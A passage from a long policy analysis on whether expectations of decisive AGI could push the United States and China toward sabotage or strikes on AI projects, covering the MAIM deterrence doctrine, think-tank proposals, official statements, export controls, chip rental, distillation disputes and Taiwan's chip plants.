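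The power grid is a poor comparison in one respect, because everyone would notice a national blackout and the United States would be responding to harm already done. A state enforcing MAIM has to decide, before any harm, whether research in another country is fully automated or only mostly automated. By October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that the early stages of a self-reinforcing cycle were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become so important in building AI. The leading companies are thus moving toward the proposed line through their ordinary work, and a nervous government might misjudge when they cross it by a year in either direction.

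### Would the sabotage work?

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr don't think the threat is believable. Mazarr restates their case as saying that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Wildeford and Delaney add that the attacker would have to worry about retaliation. The 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack, so a Chinese leader planning even a digital attack on American AI might decide that American domination was the smaller risk.

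Lesser forms of sabotage might only cause delay. Developers watch training runs closely, and if someone corrupts a run, they can go back to an earlier saved version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's enrichment plant, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI. In the strategy games that Abecassis has seen, American and Chinese players routinely sabotage each other's AI projects. This slows both sides, but he has yet to see a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even strikes stopped development, though he notes that his sample is small.

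Hendrycks and Khoja think these critics underrate how exposed AI is to sabotage. The largest data centers cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that companies can't easily put them underground. Most laboratories have lax security. The supply chains for the best chips are so fragile that a powerful state could block them for months or years. Fixing all this would take time and money that a company in a race doesn't want to spend.

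It is harder to explain why a government would stop its AI program just because a rival might sabotage it. Rehman and his coauthors argue that a state loses about as much by giving up its program as by having it sabotaged. If so, the state might as well keep going and hope that the saboteurs fail.

Suppose a program is worth 100 to a government if it succeeds, and nothing if the government abandons it or a rival wrecks it. If a rival can wreck it 80% of the time, the government still has an expected gain of 20, minus what it spends on the attempt. It will stop only if that spending exceeds 20, if sabotage almost never fails, or if the rival threatens to take away something else. Abecassis expects states to end up relying on such threats. He contrasts *deterrence by denial*, which makes an action likely to fail, with *deterrence by punishment*, which makes a state regret the action even if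 it succeeds. Denial is usually calmer. If sabotage can't deny a rival superintelligence, MAIM will have to depend on punishment, which means threatening power stations, fleets or cities.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Each attack would signal growing alarm. The rival would have to spend heavily on protection, and might choose safer research methods to avoid provoking more attacks. If it still continued and refused all talks, other states would know that it was hostile and could consider "sober next steps", which the paper doesn't specify. But if a rival has already continued despite the milder attacks, few options remain except the punishment that Abecassis predicted.

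### Would it hide the race, or speed it up?

A government that expects sabotage can hide its laboratories, fortify them, or speed up its work. Mazarr and his colleagues argued that the threat gives a state an incentive to get through the dangerous period quickly, because a state that reached superintelligence before the attack came could probably prevent it. Wildeford and Delaney describe a corresponding American strategy, which they call risky. The United States could promise massive retaliation for any attack on its AI, fortify its data centers, and make its progress as hard as possible to assess.

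Better security at AI projects could also force a frightened leader, who might otherwise have settled for a cyberattack, to choose between a missile strike and doing nothing. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer mutual deterrence to an all-out race because, in principle, it slows both sides. But they note that better surveillance might make covert sabotage infeasible, and that frontier projects might become very resistant to cyberattack. Missiles would then be the only threat left, which they call "a dangerously unstable situation".

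This is why Hendrycks and colleagues want projects to stay vulnerable to the mildest attacks, so that no rival feels driven to the worst ones. They have a point, but the RAND study of preventive attack recommended the opposite, dispersing and hardening data centers so that an attack is less likely to succeed. Which advice is better depends mainly on how frightened the rival is. A moderately worried government will probably give up on a well-protected target, but one that expects to lose everything may use a bigger weapon.

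Governments are likely to choose to protect their data centers. Stronger security also keeps out criminals, terrorists and commercial spies, and an American president would struggle to tell voters that the country's data centers should remain open to Chinese sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive race with heavily protected data centers would bring panic and uncontrolled escalation. They may well be right. That gives the two governments a reason to hold back together, but each still has a reason to protect itself whatever the other does.

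### Three premises that have to hold together

Oscar Delaney, writing for IAPS in late 2025, reduced MAIM to three claims about a world in which the United States leads:

1. China expects to lose almost all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this a probability of about 70%.
2. If so, China attacks American AI projects, and the attacks delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
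3. If both of these hold, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

All three must be true for MAIM to restrain the United States. He treats them as largely independent and multiplies them, which gives about 25%. The same figures imply what happens when one of the claims fails:

| Outcome | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| China doesn't expect to lose its power | 1 − 0.7 | 30% |
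| China expects it, but no attack causes a delay of six months | 0.7 × 0.4 | 28% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States backs down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 25% |
| China attacks effectively and the United States does not back down | 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.4 | 17% |

The warning depends on only the first two of the doctrine's three premises. Delaney puts the probability of an effective attack at 42% and estimates that the Americans would refuse to give way in two-fifths of those cases. He is far more pessimistic than Burdette and Demelash, who considered war unlikely.

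The gap is smaller than it looks, because Delaney's attacks include cyberattacks and anonymous sabotage, which he thinks China is much more likely to use than missiles. The United States might also refuse to back down without going to war, by rebuilding in better-protected places. The estimates are also one analyst's opinion. Multiplying them treats the premises as more independent than they are, as he partly recognizes, because Beijing would be less likely to attack if it expected Washington to fight back.

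His second premise counts only attacks that cause a real delay. If China merely threatened to attack and the United States slowed down, MAIM would have achieved what a believer in deterrence most wants, yet the case would fall into the table's second row, together with failed attacks and Chinese inaction. So 25% may understate the chance that fear of sabotage slows AI development, though it doesn't understate the chance of attacks.

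Delaney also shows that people who disagree about MAIM should want opposite policies. Those who prefer it to an American race should favor putting data centers in remote places, accepting less than the highest level of cybersecurity, and making Chinese leaders more aware of the risks of racing. Those who prefer the race should favor hardening data centers, reassuring China, and threatening severe retaliation.

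### How far MAIM supports the warning

*Superintelligence Strategy* starts from the expectation that superintelligence is coming and will be decisive, and concludes that a sensible government would prepare to sabotage its rivals. Few documents connect those two beliefs to an attack as directly. The people who wrote it hold the beliefs themselves, have influence in Washington or Silicon Valley, and think the conclusion is correct. The paper is therefore good evidence that intelligent advisers can reason from these beliefs to recommending preparations for sabotage. It is much weaker evidence that a president would order an attack, because its argument rests on what states have an interest in doing, and states have often left a rival's weapons program alone despite having a plausible reason to attack it.

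Hendrycks and Khoja would say they are trying to restrain an impulse that already exists. They argue that governments that lose hope of disrupting or copying a rival's AI by milder means might turn to outright preventive war, and they name Russia as a candidate. An escalation ladder gives such governments an alternative. If they would attack even without the ladder, then advance warnings, remote data centers and inspections can only help. But if they would mostly hold back, a doctrine that makes sabotage normal could cause attacks that would not otherwise have happened.

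States constantly spy on nuclear-armed rivals, and the United States has tried cyber sabotage against North Korea. Something like the lower rungs of MAIM's escalation ladder would therefore probably exist without a doctrine, and there MAIM mostly describes what states already do. But governments have nearly always avoided open strikes on a nuclear power's most valued projects. MAIM might make such strikes easier to consider by giving them a place in an agreed sequence.

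Options short of war carry their own risk. In the model, a leader who would never start a war over AGI might still approve, on much weaker evidence, a step with a small chance of leading to one. An escalation ladder consists of such steps. Each may be reasonable when a leader takes it, but the rival may respond to every one.

The doctrine also depends on spreading the beliefs that make sabotage tempting. Deterrence works only if each government knows what the other fears, and Wildeford and Delaney doubted in 2025 that either government understood MAIM in this way. Its supporters would have to persuade leaders of both governments that superintelligence is near enough and decisive enough to justify an attack. If they succeeded but failed to secure the inspections, the agreed red lines or the vulnerable data centers, the leaders would have the motive for sabotage without the safeguards, which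 would be worse than the current situation.

Hendrycks and Khoja explained how MAIM differs from nuclear retaliation by comparing it to "the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts". They wrote this three months after the American strikes on Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again, and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

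## How close are Washington and Beijing to acting on the belief?

Most of the people who recommend or predict sabotage work at think tanks. They can influence a government but cannot order an attack. The public evidence on whether a government might order one consists of what analysts propose, what officials say they believe, what governments have planned, and what they have done.

Official statements are stronger evidence than analysts' proposals, plans are stronger than statements, and action is the strongest. Analysts can recommend a strike without having to live with the consequences. Officials can't, but they also speak to please voters and impress rivals. Planning takes staff and time, which suggests that somebody in power thinks the subject is worth it, but even detailed plans may never be carried out, as with American plans against China's nuclear weapons program in 1964. The warning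 is about action, and most of what has become public since 2025 is proposals and statements.

### A proposal to rehearse

The proposal that drew the most attention is in *Superpowers and AGI*, which CNAS published on August 27, 2026. Jacob Stokes, who wrote it, was a national security official in the Obama administration. He makes no forecast about AGI. He supposes that it exists or is about to, and asks what choices the United States and China would then face in four phases:

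1. Both states are pursuing AGI.
2. One state is on the cusp of it.
3. One state has it and the other does not.
4. Both states have it.

The commitment problem implies that the second phase is the most dangerous for the state that is behind, because it seems to be losing its last chance to prevent the shift in power. In the third, a state with a monopoly might use force to keep it. Stokes adds that the phases might blur together if AGI arrives gradually or out of sight. A government could then believe that its rival was about to reach AGI when both were still years away.

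Two of his nine recommendations directly concern the warning. He wants the United States to hold a scenario exercise on when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and to prepare to copy or steal the technology if China gets it first. The others are milder and include tracking the inputs to AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China about AI, and cushioning the effects of AGI on society.

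A government that expects to steal a copy of its rival's AGI has less reason to destroy it, so the recommendation to steal is not as warlike as it sounds. Stokes thinks China's own record of taking American technology would justify the theft, but he admits that it has been decades since American intelligence agencies were organized to collect technological secrets. If they can't learn to do it in time, the government would have only the harsher options.

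### How an exercise became a bombing plan

Wilkins's headline, that Stokes said it was time to "consider" strikes on Chinese data centers, was roughly accurate. Other headlines went further. *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* (Collins, 2026) attributed that instruction to Stokes. In Germany, WinFuture's *Irrer Vorschlag* ("crazy proposal", 2026) said that the United States *should* bomb them.

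Wilkins quotes Stokes as writing that "data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions", and that a state which had fallen behind could try to sabotage the leader's AGI by infiltration or cyberattack. Some readers accused the press of making the story up because they could not find "bombing" or "espionage" in the report. Neither word appears in the executive summary or the introduction. Stokes thought that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. This is optimistic, since the United States has left open a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack.

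He was more cautious about bombing, which he called the most dangerous option and the most likely to end in war, according to a French account, *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*. He also wrote that bombing would cross a major threshold in relations between the two countries. So military strikes, including preventive ones, are among the options he wants Washington to examine, and the exaggeration was to present this as a recommendation to carry them out. Wilkins also wrote that the report assumes AGI is inevitable, but the report only supposes this for the sake of argument.

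The story reached Chinese readers within days through *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (2026), an article on the Shanghai news site Guancha (观察者网). Its headline says an American think tank proposed attacking Chinese data centers and calls the idea extremely reckless. The article concedes that a think tank does not make American policy, but argues that openly discussing such strikes is enough to poison the atmosphere.

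William Hartung, an American arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington watchdog group, warned that any strike on Chinese data centers would risk a shooting war between two nuclear powers. He called it "extremely reckless" to attack them on the basis of how China might or might not use them in the future.

Hartung's first point is about cost, and Stokes seems to agree with it. The second point is harder to answer. A data center that trains a dangerous model may look much the same from outside as one that serves online shops, and American intelligence struggled even to assess China's nuclear plants in 1964.

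A defender of Stokes could reply that an exercise is a good place to discover such problems. Robert Johnson's State Department studies made an attack on China's bomb program less attractive, and an exercise on AGI might do the same if the players are free to conclude that the technology would not be decisive, or that they couldn't tell how close China was. If the organizers stipulate that AGI would be decisive and that the players know how close China is, the players can only argue about how to attack.

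### What American officials say they believe

President Trump's administration often talks about beating China. In his foreword to the AI Action Plan of July 2025, Trump called "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. David Sacks, his chief adviser on AI, had said in January that no American should accept a world in which China could outcompete the United States in AI and reap the economic and military benefits.

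TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks*, which reports both statements, notes that the Action Plan never mentions AGI. Dean Ball, who worked on the plan in the White House until August 2025, told the magazine that there was a lot of skepticism inside the administration about AI that improves itself in an accelerating loop. He thought most of his former colleagues considered this "overblown and unlikely to happen".

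These officials saw China as a rival and thought it mattered who was ahead, but they did not seem to expect a point after which the loser could never catch up. A government with that view will try to develop AI faster, by cutting regulation and building data centers, and has no obvious reason to attack its rival. Chinese officials may still read the word "dominance" as more threatening, because Trump doesn't explain in his foreword how long the dominance should last or what it is for.

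Ball was describing the mood of 2025, and briefings on the cryptography discoveries of 2026 could have changed some minds since.

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, took the more dramatic possibilities seriously, but his stated fear was that AI itself might go catastrophically wrong. He told TIME that he saw no contradiction between making AI safe and trying hard to win the race. An official who fears both an accident and defeat has a motive to stop a reckless Chinese project, but also a reason to talk to Beijing, since an accident would harm both countries.

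The strongest claim that officials are moving toward force comes from Mark Beall, who used to work on AI at the Pentagon. In a May 2025 speech, *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, he predicted that nations might be more tempted to start what he called a preemptive war as they realized that AGI could give a decisive and possibly permanent advantage. He said that talk of bombing data centers was irresponsible but was "taking hold in capitals around the world". He didn't name any capitals or officials. In the same speech, he complained that many people in Washington were unaware that AGI could arrive soon or discounted the possibility. He may have been describing different people in each case, but officials who don't expect AGI are unlikely to go to war over it.

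Beall's advice was mostly defensive. He wanted the United States to prepare for raids, missile strikes and assassinations aimed at its AI effort, and also to seek a "grand bargain" with China, because he thought the best anyone could do in the race to AGI was survive it. A Chinese planner who saw only the advice to prepare for attacks might conclude that America expected a war.

In *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Marine Corps University Press, Zweibelson (2026) expects AI to exceed human cognitive ability within a decade, immediately and totally disrupting strategic thought. In *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, published by the party-aligned America First Policy Institute, Mahmood (2026) urges the government to "go on offense" against Chinese efforts to steal and subvert American AI, beginning with action by Congress. Both are opinion pieces, though officers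 and legislators may read them.

Europe shows that believing AGI is imminent may lead to little action by itself. In 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) cites her remark as a sign that governments increasingly assume AGI may come soon. Hardly any American official of her rank has been so definite in public. But the European Union does not regard the United States as an enemy, and according to the same study, its problem is that it has prepared too little for AGI.

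### What Washington has planned

At least one American administration has planned for AGI at the highest level. In 2022 Sullivan began a series of meetings in the White House Situation Room to prepare for its possible arrival. He told TIME that the Departments of Defense, State, Energy and Commerce took part, along with the White House science office and the Director of National Intelligence. Officials tried to anticipate what the United States and China would each do, and simulated the two sides competing to see how a race might unfold.

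The details are classified, and Sullivan won't disclose how the exercises ended, so outsiders can't tell whether the players considered sabotage or strikes, or whether they rejected them. The meetings show that senior officials already thought several years ago that AGI deserved their time. They don't show that those officials expected AGI soon, because governments also plan for many things they consider unlikely.

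Other exercises have been close to government but not part of it. A RAND report describes the "Day After AGI" series, which simulates a meeting of the president's most senior security advisers, who must recommend a response to a sudden crisis over frontier AI. In July 2026, researchers at CSIS, another Washington think tank, ran a game with members of two House committees. CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes the game, in which a bipartisan group played Washington and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. The game was about defending the United States against hackers, so it is poor evidence that Washington wants to attack.

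Stokes's public appeals also hint that US agencies may not have started planning for intervention against a Chinese AGI. Guancha reported that at an online event in September 2026, he said the Pentagon, the National Security Agency and others should start working out what intelligence they would need to justify intervening. He probably would not have said this if he knew they had already started. But he left government years ago and may not know, and the agencies would not announce such work, just as they did not in Kennedy's time.

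### Does Beijing want AGI?

China's leaders say much less about AGI than American companies do. CNAS considers four rival interpretations of how far China is pursuing AGI and concludes that a messy, still-developing mix of all four best describes Chinese policy. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it is not yet the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley, and might never be.

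The Wire China's *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (2025) calls the idea of a race between the two countries powerful but misleading, because Beijing puts long-term development first. After Chinese companies matched the best Western models, the government redoubled its efforts to spread AI through the economy under its AI+ Initiative. The Wire China found no sign of a major investment in a Chinese Manhattan Project for AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* likewise describes Chinese developers as competing in other ways, partly because of industry constraints and partly because of what the government wants.

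Johnson (2025), writing for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, disagrees. He thinks the party-state now regards AGI as both attainable and necessary, and that Beijing is pursuing it while also spreading ordinary AI. He cites policy documents and the behavior of companies, including a statement by the head of Alibaba that AGI is a certainty and that superintelligence is the ultimate goal.

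An Alibaba executive has the same reasons to say this as an American executive, and he has no military authority. *Does China care about AGI?* (2026), from the Chinese technology newsletter High Capacity, reports that Chinese technology leaders and researchers talk openly about AGI, while policymakers don't seem focused on a race to it. Johnson's argument blurs this distinction between the two groups. China has no visible crash program, which supports the newsletter's view, although a government that expected sabotage would have good reason to hide one.

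The warning, though, depends more on what Beijing expects of the Americans than on what it wants for itself, since a government with no interest in building AGI could still be terrified of a rival that had it. The Chinese debate is fairly reassuring on this point. An article in American Affairs describes two schools of thought. One holds that the best path to AGI is embodied AI, such as robots and self-driving cars that learn from the physical world, and that making language models ever larger will not get there. Recent national documents, including the Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, mention embodied AI. The other school, perhaps more influential in practice, treats AI as a general-purpose technology like electricity.

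A leader of the first school would doubt that the giant American data centers are close to producing AGI. A leader of the second would expect the country that uses AI best to gain the advantage over many years. Neither would have much reason to bomb a data center to stop a training run, but an American success could suddenly change their minds.

The same split could surprise Washington. Stokes cites figures from the research group Epoch AI that put the United States some months ahead in frontier models, but he thinks China might make a sudden breakthrough in robotics or embodied AI. American analysts watching for enormous training runs might miss the signs, or worry so much about missing them that they mistake ordinary progress in robotics for a breakthrough.

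American analysts can also read too much into Chinese speeches. In July 2026, Xi Jinping presented Beijing as the leader of a new global order for AI, and CSIS took this as a declaration that China intends to dominate the United States in the AI race. Wanting to set the world's rules for AI doesn't show that Xi thinks AGI is near, or that he would fight to get it first.

### Would Beijing rather follow and copy?

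Karl Mueller suggests, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, that China might let the Americans reach AGI first and then copy it. That has become easier to believe. Mahmood, who is far more hostile to Beijing than Mueller, also calls China a "fast-following adversary". He accuses it of stealing American AI directly and of *distillation*, training a model on a stronger model's answers.

American AI companies are tempting targets for theft. Lohn (2026), testifying before the congressional commission on China, described them as relatively new, with little experience of sophisticated espionage and a business that depends on giving huge numbers of people access to their technology. He said that China had only limited reasons to steal AI until recently, but that this was changing. More theft would suggest that Beijing values American AI more highly, which is a step toward the decisiveness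 belief, but also that it has found a better response to its fear than an attack.

Mahmood accuses China of sabotaging American AI development as well as of theft, although sabotage would wreck the work a thief hopes to copy. A government might still do both by stealing from one company and hampering another. But his institute wants Congress to act, so his accusation is much weaker evidence for the warning than an independently confirmed case of Chinese sabotage would be.

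Copying also has limits. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, and American companies keep some of their best systems unreleased. A stolen model still needs a lot of computing power to run. Most importantly, copying makes sense only if there is time to catch up. A Chinese leader who became convinced that AI was about to improve itself very quickly might decide that even a perfect copy would arrive too late, which would renew the case for sabotage. Better American security could also make sabotage more attractive by preventing theft. The preference for copying therefore helps keep the peace only as long as Chinese leaders expect the American lead to be temporary and American secrets to leak.

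### Data centers are now military targets

Neither Washington nor Beijing is publicly known to have attacked the other's AI program to stop it from reaching AGI. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China, but people disagree about how much expectations of AGI motivated that policy.

In March 2026, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran nonetheless bombed Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Amazon rents out computing power to businesses and governments, and its buildings in the Gulf were valuable, American-owned and within Iran's reach.

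Iran hit these buildings to strike back at a country that was already bombing it, not to prevent AGI. Nothing suggests that it chose them because of a model that somebody might train there. It also could not have hoped to halt American progress in AI this way, since the leading companies have far more computing power in the United States.

The March attacks still matter to anyone planning a preventive strike because they set a precedent for bombing commercial data centers. Planners can now study how the buildings held up and how their customers and the host governments coped. The precedent may also make such targets seem more ordinary, just as each attack on a nuclear site gave the next attacker an example to cite.

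The location of data centers also matters. In his 2025 speech, Beall defended a deal to supply American AI technology to the Emirates and thought the United States might need twenty more like it. Data centers abroad spread American influence, but an enemy can hit one without bombing American soil and might expect a milder response. If companies train their most advanced models in such places, a frightened rival would have a target it could attack with less apparent risk of starting a general war.

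The United States was already bombing Iran when Iran hit the Amazon buildings, so we don't know how it would respond to a similar attack in peacetime.

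## Do strict export controls come from the same belief, and do they raise the risk of conflict?

The United States has tried for four years to limit China's supply of computing power. On October 7, 2022, the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and many machines China would need to make its own. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of these chips, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. The controls apply to factories abroad through a rule that covers foreign goods made with American technology.

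If the officials behind the export controls thought AGI was near and would be decisive, then a government has already acted on the beliefs that the warning describes, though it used trade law instead of force.

### What the officials had in mind

Three weeks before the controls came out, Sullivan (2022), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, dropped the old goal of staying a couple of generations ahead of rivals in chips and said the United States "must maintain as large of a lead as possible". He didn't mention AGI, and he listed AI as one of several important technologies, along with quantum computing, biotechnology and clean energy. He said the sanctions on Russia had shown that export controls could harm adversaries and gradually weaken their armies.

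Officials later spoke more frankly about the controls. *Implementing the Biden Administration's China Strategy* (Chivvis, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment history that draws on interviews with them, reports that they saw the restrictions as essential to winning the race to AGI. The White House technology team expected AI to improve exponentially with computing power, so a small early restriction would have a large effect later. The Pentagon had the more ordinary worry that China's army was catching up.

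Ben Buchanan, who advised President Biden on AI, says in ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber* that the controls "don't need AGI assumptions", and that officials justified them by what the chips could do for nuclear weapons and codebreaking. But officials can have motives that they leave out of their justification. In the same interview, Buchanan traces his own conviction to research from around 2020 on how predictably AI improves with more computing power. In a 2025 exchange with the journalist Ezra Klein, excerpted in *The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*, he said that the team had been laying a foundation for something that would arrive after they left office.

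Graham Webster interviewed former officials for *WIRED* and found that some of them thought AGI or a self-improving system might be "just over the technical horizon". The political scientist Henry Farrell quotes this in Programmable Mutter's *The twilight of tech unilateralism* and guesses that self-improvement was the most important assumption behind the controls. A seller that cuts off a customer loses income and influence. Farrell reasons that those losses would be trivial if AGI then gave the United States a permanent lead, but that much of the case for the controls fails if it doesn't.

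The belief that AI would be decisive is better documented here than the belief that AGI was imminent. Many officials thought that whoever led in AI would gain a great deal, but only some thought AGI was close. The slow pace of the work fits this, since officials who thought AGI was two years away would probably have hurried. They had an initial plan by late 2021 but argued over it for most of a year, because the Treasury thought China would catch up anyway and preferred to keep it dependent on American technology.

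### How the race story reached Washington

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how the idea of a race with China spread from technology companies and research institutes into government. In 2021 a national commission led by Eric Schmidt, who later became a proponent of MAIM, recommended tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology had been working on similar proposals. Several people from the commission and the center then joined the Biden White House and wrote the export control policy.

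Some of those who spread the race story stood to gain financially from it. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project", and that his company needed billions in public money to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. Transformer, which is critical of the race story, discloses that its main funder, a foundation, also paid for much of the Georgetown center's work.

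By its account, the full set of ideas (AGI is near, it will arrive suddenly, and the winner will dominate for good) became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the first controls were introduced. Expectations of AGI therefore explain the later tightening better than they explain the original decision.

Under President Trump the motives changed again. Dean Ball, who worked on Trump's AI Action Plan, told The Wire China (*Walling Off China*, 2025) that the idea that the controls were about the Chinese army was "a nice lie people in DC have told themselves". He thought they were about ordinary economic competition. In August 2025 the administration reversed a ban on selling China a weaker Nvidia chip, the H20, in return for 15 percent of the proceeds. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, had dismissed the idea of imminent AGI as a harmful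 distraction.

A government that thought these chips would permanently settle the balance of power would not allow their sale to China in exchange for 15 percent of the revenue. Some Trump officials argued for the sales on strategic grounds, saying that Chinese companies would otherwise build their own chip industry. But that argument also depends on a long competition in which market share matters.

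### How a trade rule could lead to a conflict

The controls might raise the risk of conflict whatever the motive behind them, because Beijing has to judge the motive from outside. The mechanism has four steps:

1. Washington cuts off the chips, and Chinese leaders conclude that it wants to hold China down.
2. AI improves with computing power, so they expect the gap between the two countries to widen.
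3. They expect to bargain from a weaker position later, and because of the commitment problem they cannot rely on American promises about how Washington will use its strength.
4. They respond while they still can. They may retaliate, evade the controls or steal the technology, or they may come to see Taiwan's chip plants differently.

A Chinese official who read Sullivan's speech would have learned that Washington wanted the largest possible lead and saw export controls as a way to gradually weaken an enemy's army. American planners knew that a race could end badly. According to Briefly's *Did America just lose the AI race to China?*, the classified White House exercise of 2022 covered trade wars and real wars, but not the possibility that a later president would roll back the controls.

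The second step is weaker, because many Chinese policymakers see AI as something like electricity, which a country can adopt gradually. Beijing has even put its own limits on imports of Nvidia chips. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) describes a Chinese company getting around both governments' rules at once. If China's leaders expected a decisive AGI within two years, they would probably be buying every chip they could get. They may instead be forcing their companies to prepare for the day Washington cuts them off completely, but then too they are acting as if they have time.

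### What China did in return

China treated Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 as a military matter, but it treated the loss of the world's best chips two months later as an economic one. After the visit by Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, China fired missiles over the island, held a week of military exercises and cut off talks between the Chinese and American armed forces. Chivvis counts October's chip controls among the causes of a deepening crisis in relations, yet in November Xi Jinping met Biden in Bali and they agreed to resume several kinds of talks.

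Its later responses were economic too, and they became more effective:

| When | What the United States did | What China did | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Tightened controls on memory chips and chipmaking tools | Banned exports to the United States of key minerals for chipmaking, and opened an antitrust case against Nvidia | More restrictions on both sides |
| May to July 2025 | Restricted chip-design software, in reply to a Chinese halt in rare-earth exports | Agreed to resume some rare-earth sales | Washington lifted the software restrictions |
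| September to November 2025 | Issued the Affiliates Rule, which extended its blacklist to companies' subsidiaries | Announced new limits on exports of rare earths and magnets | Both governments suspended their measures |

The first row comes from Axios' *Biden ratchets up AI chip war with China* (2024), the second from The Wire China and the third from Blank Rome's *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" for One Year, Effective November 10* (2025). China dominates the supply of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need to make strong magnets for cars, missiles and many other products.

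The dispute over export controls escalated as each side found new things to withhold, but it also worked as bargaining. China learned that it could win concessions from the United States without using force, and a government with effective economic leverage has less need for military action. The danger would grow if the United States found other suppliers of rare earths and kept its own controls, because China would then have lost its mildest effective response.

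### Renting and copying

Chinese companies also found ways around the controls. Until recently, a company in Beijing could legally rent Nvidia chips in a data center abroad, because the Commerce Department did not count cloud computing as an export. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to let the department regulate it, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).

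The matter became urgent in July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model good enough to alarm Silicon Valley. *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of acquiring servers with banned chips, using others in Thailand, and distilling Anthropic's Fable model. By August the Commerce Department was studying how Chinese companies rent chips abroad (Stanciuc, 2026, *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips*).

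On September 8, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported that month. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Kratsios accepts legitimate distillation but objects to the covert kind. Reuters reported in November that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique in July talks. One American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had caught up, while two people who know the Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

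The rule that took effect on November 19 closed much of the rental route. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips need a license if they know a data center will use the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold for "significant" is roughly equal to 760 Nvidia H100 chips. By comparison, CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that OpenAI needed about 25,000 older, weaker chips to train GPT-4. Data centers that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license. The rule also adds license requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil.

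The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), does not show that Washington now believes in superintelligence, despite its title. The bureau writes "super intelligence" where others write "AI" and calls the United States the global leader in it, so it can't mean superintelligence in the usual sense. The rule's stated aim is to stop companies from evading existing controls. It also formally abolished an earlier control on exporting trained models, which officials who feared a Chinese AGI above all would have had good reason to keep.

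The measures seem to be slowing Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power. Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has missed its planned date for a large new model, partly because American companies have become better at blocking distillation. It released a smaller model instead and says a new design lets that model match others about three or four times its size.

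Washington is moving to stop China from both renting the chips and copying the models. A Chinese leader who can do neither has fewer peaceful ways to keep up, which makes the argument for sabotage a little stronger.

Congress may tighten export controls further. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on December 3 to attach three export-control bills to the annual defense bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months. The Commerce Department already bars those sales, so the main change would be that the president could no longer lift the ban in exchange for concessions.

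### Taiwan's chip plants

Export controls could also reduce the computing power China would lose in a war over Taiwan. Suppose Taiwan's plants supply American companies with 10 units of computing power a year and Chinese companies with 4, and each country gets 1 more from elsewhere. China is behind by 11 to 5. A war that wrecked the plants would leave both countries with 1, so China would draw level but lose four-fifths of its supply. If controls had already cut off China's 4 units, it would be behind by 11 to 1, and the same war would bring it level without reducing its supply.

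Evasion weakens this motive, because the Nvidia chips that Moonshot rents abroad are also made in Taiwan. As long as Chinese companies can use them, China benefits if the plants survive. Closing the rental route reduces that benefit.

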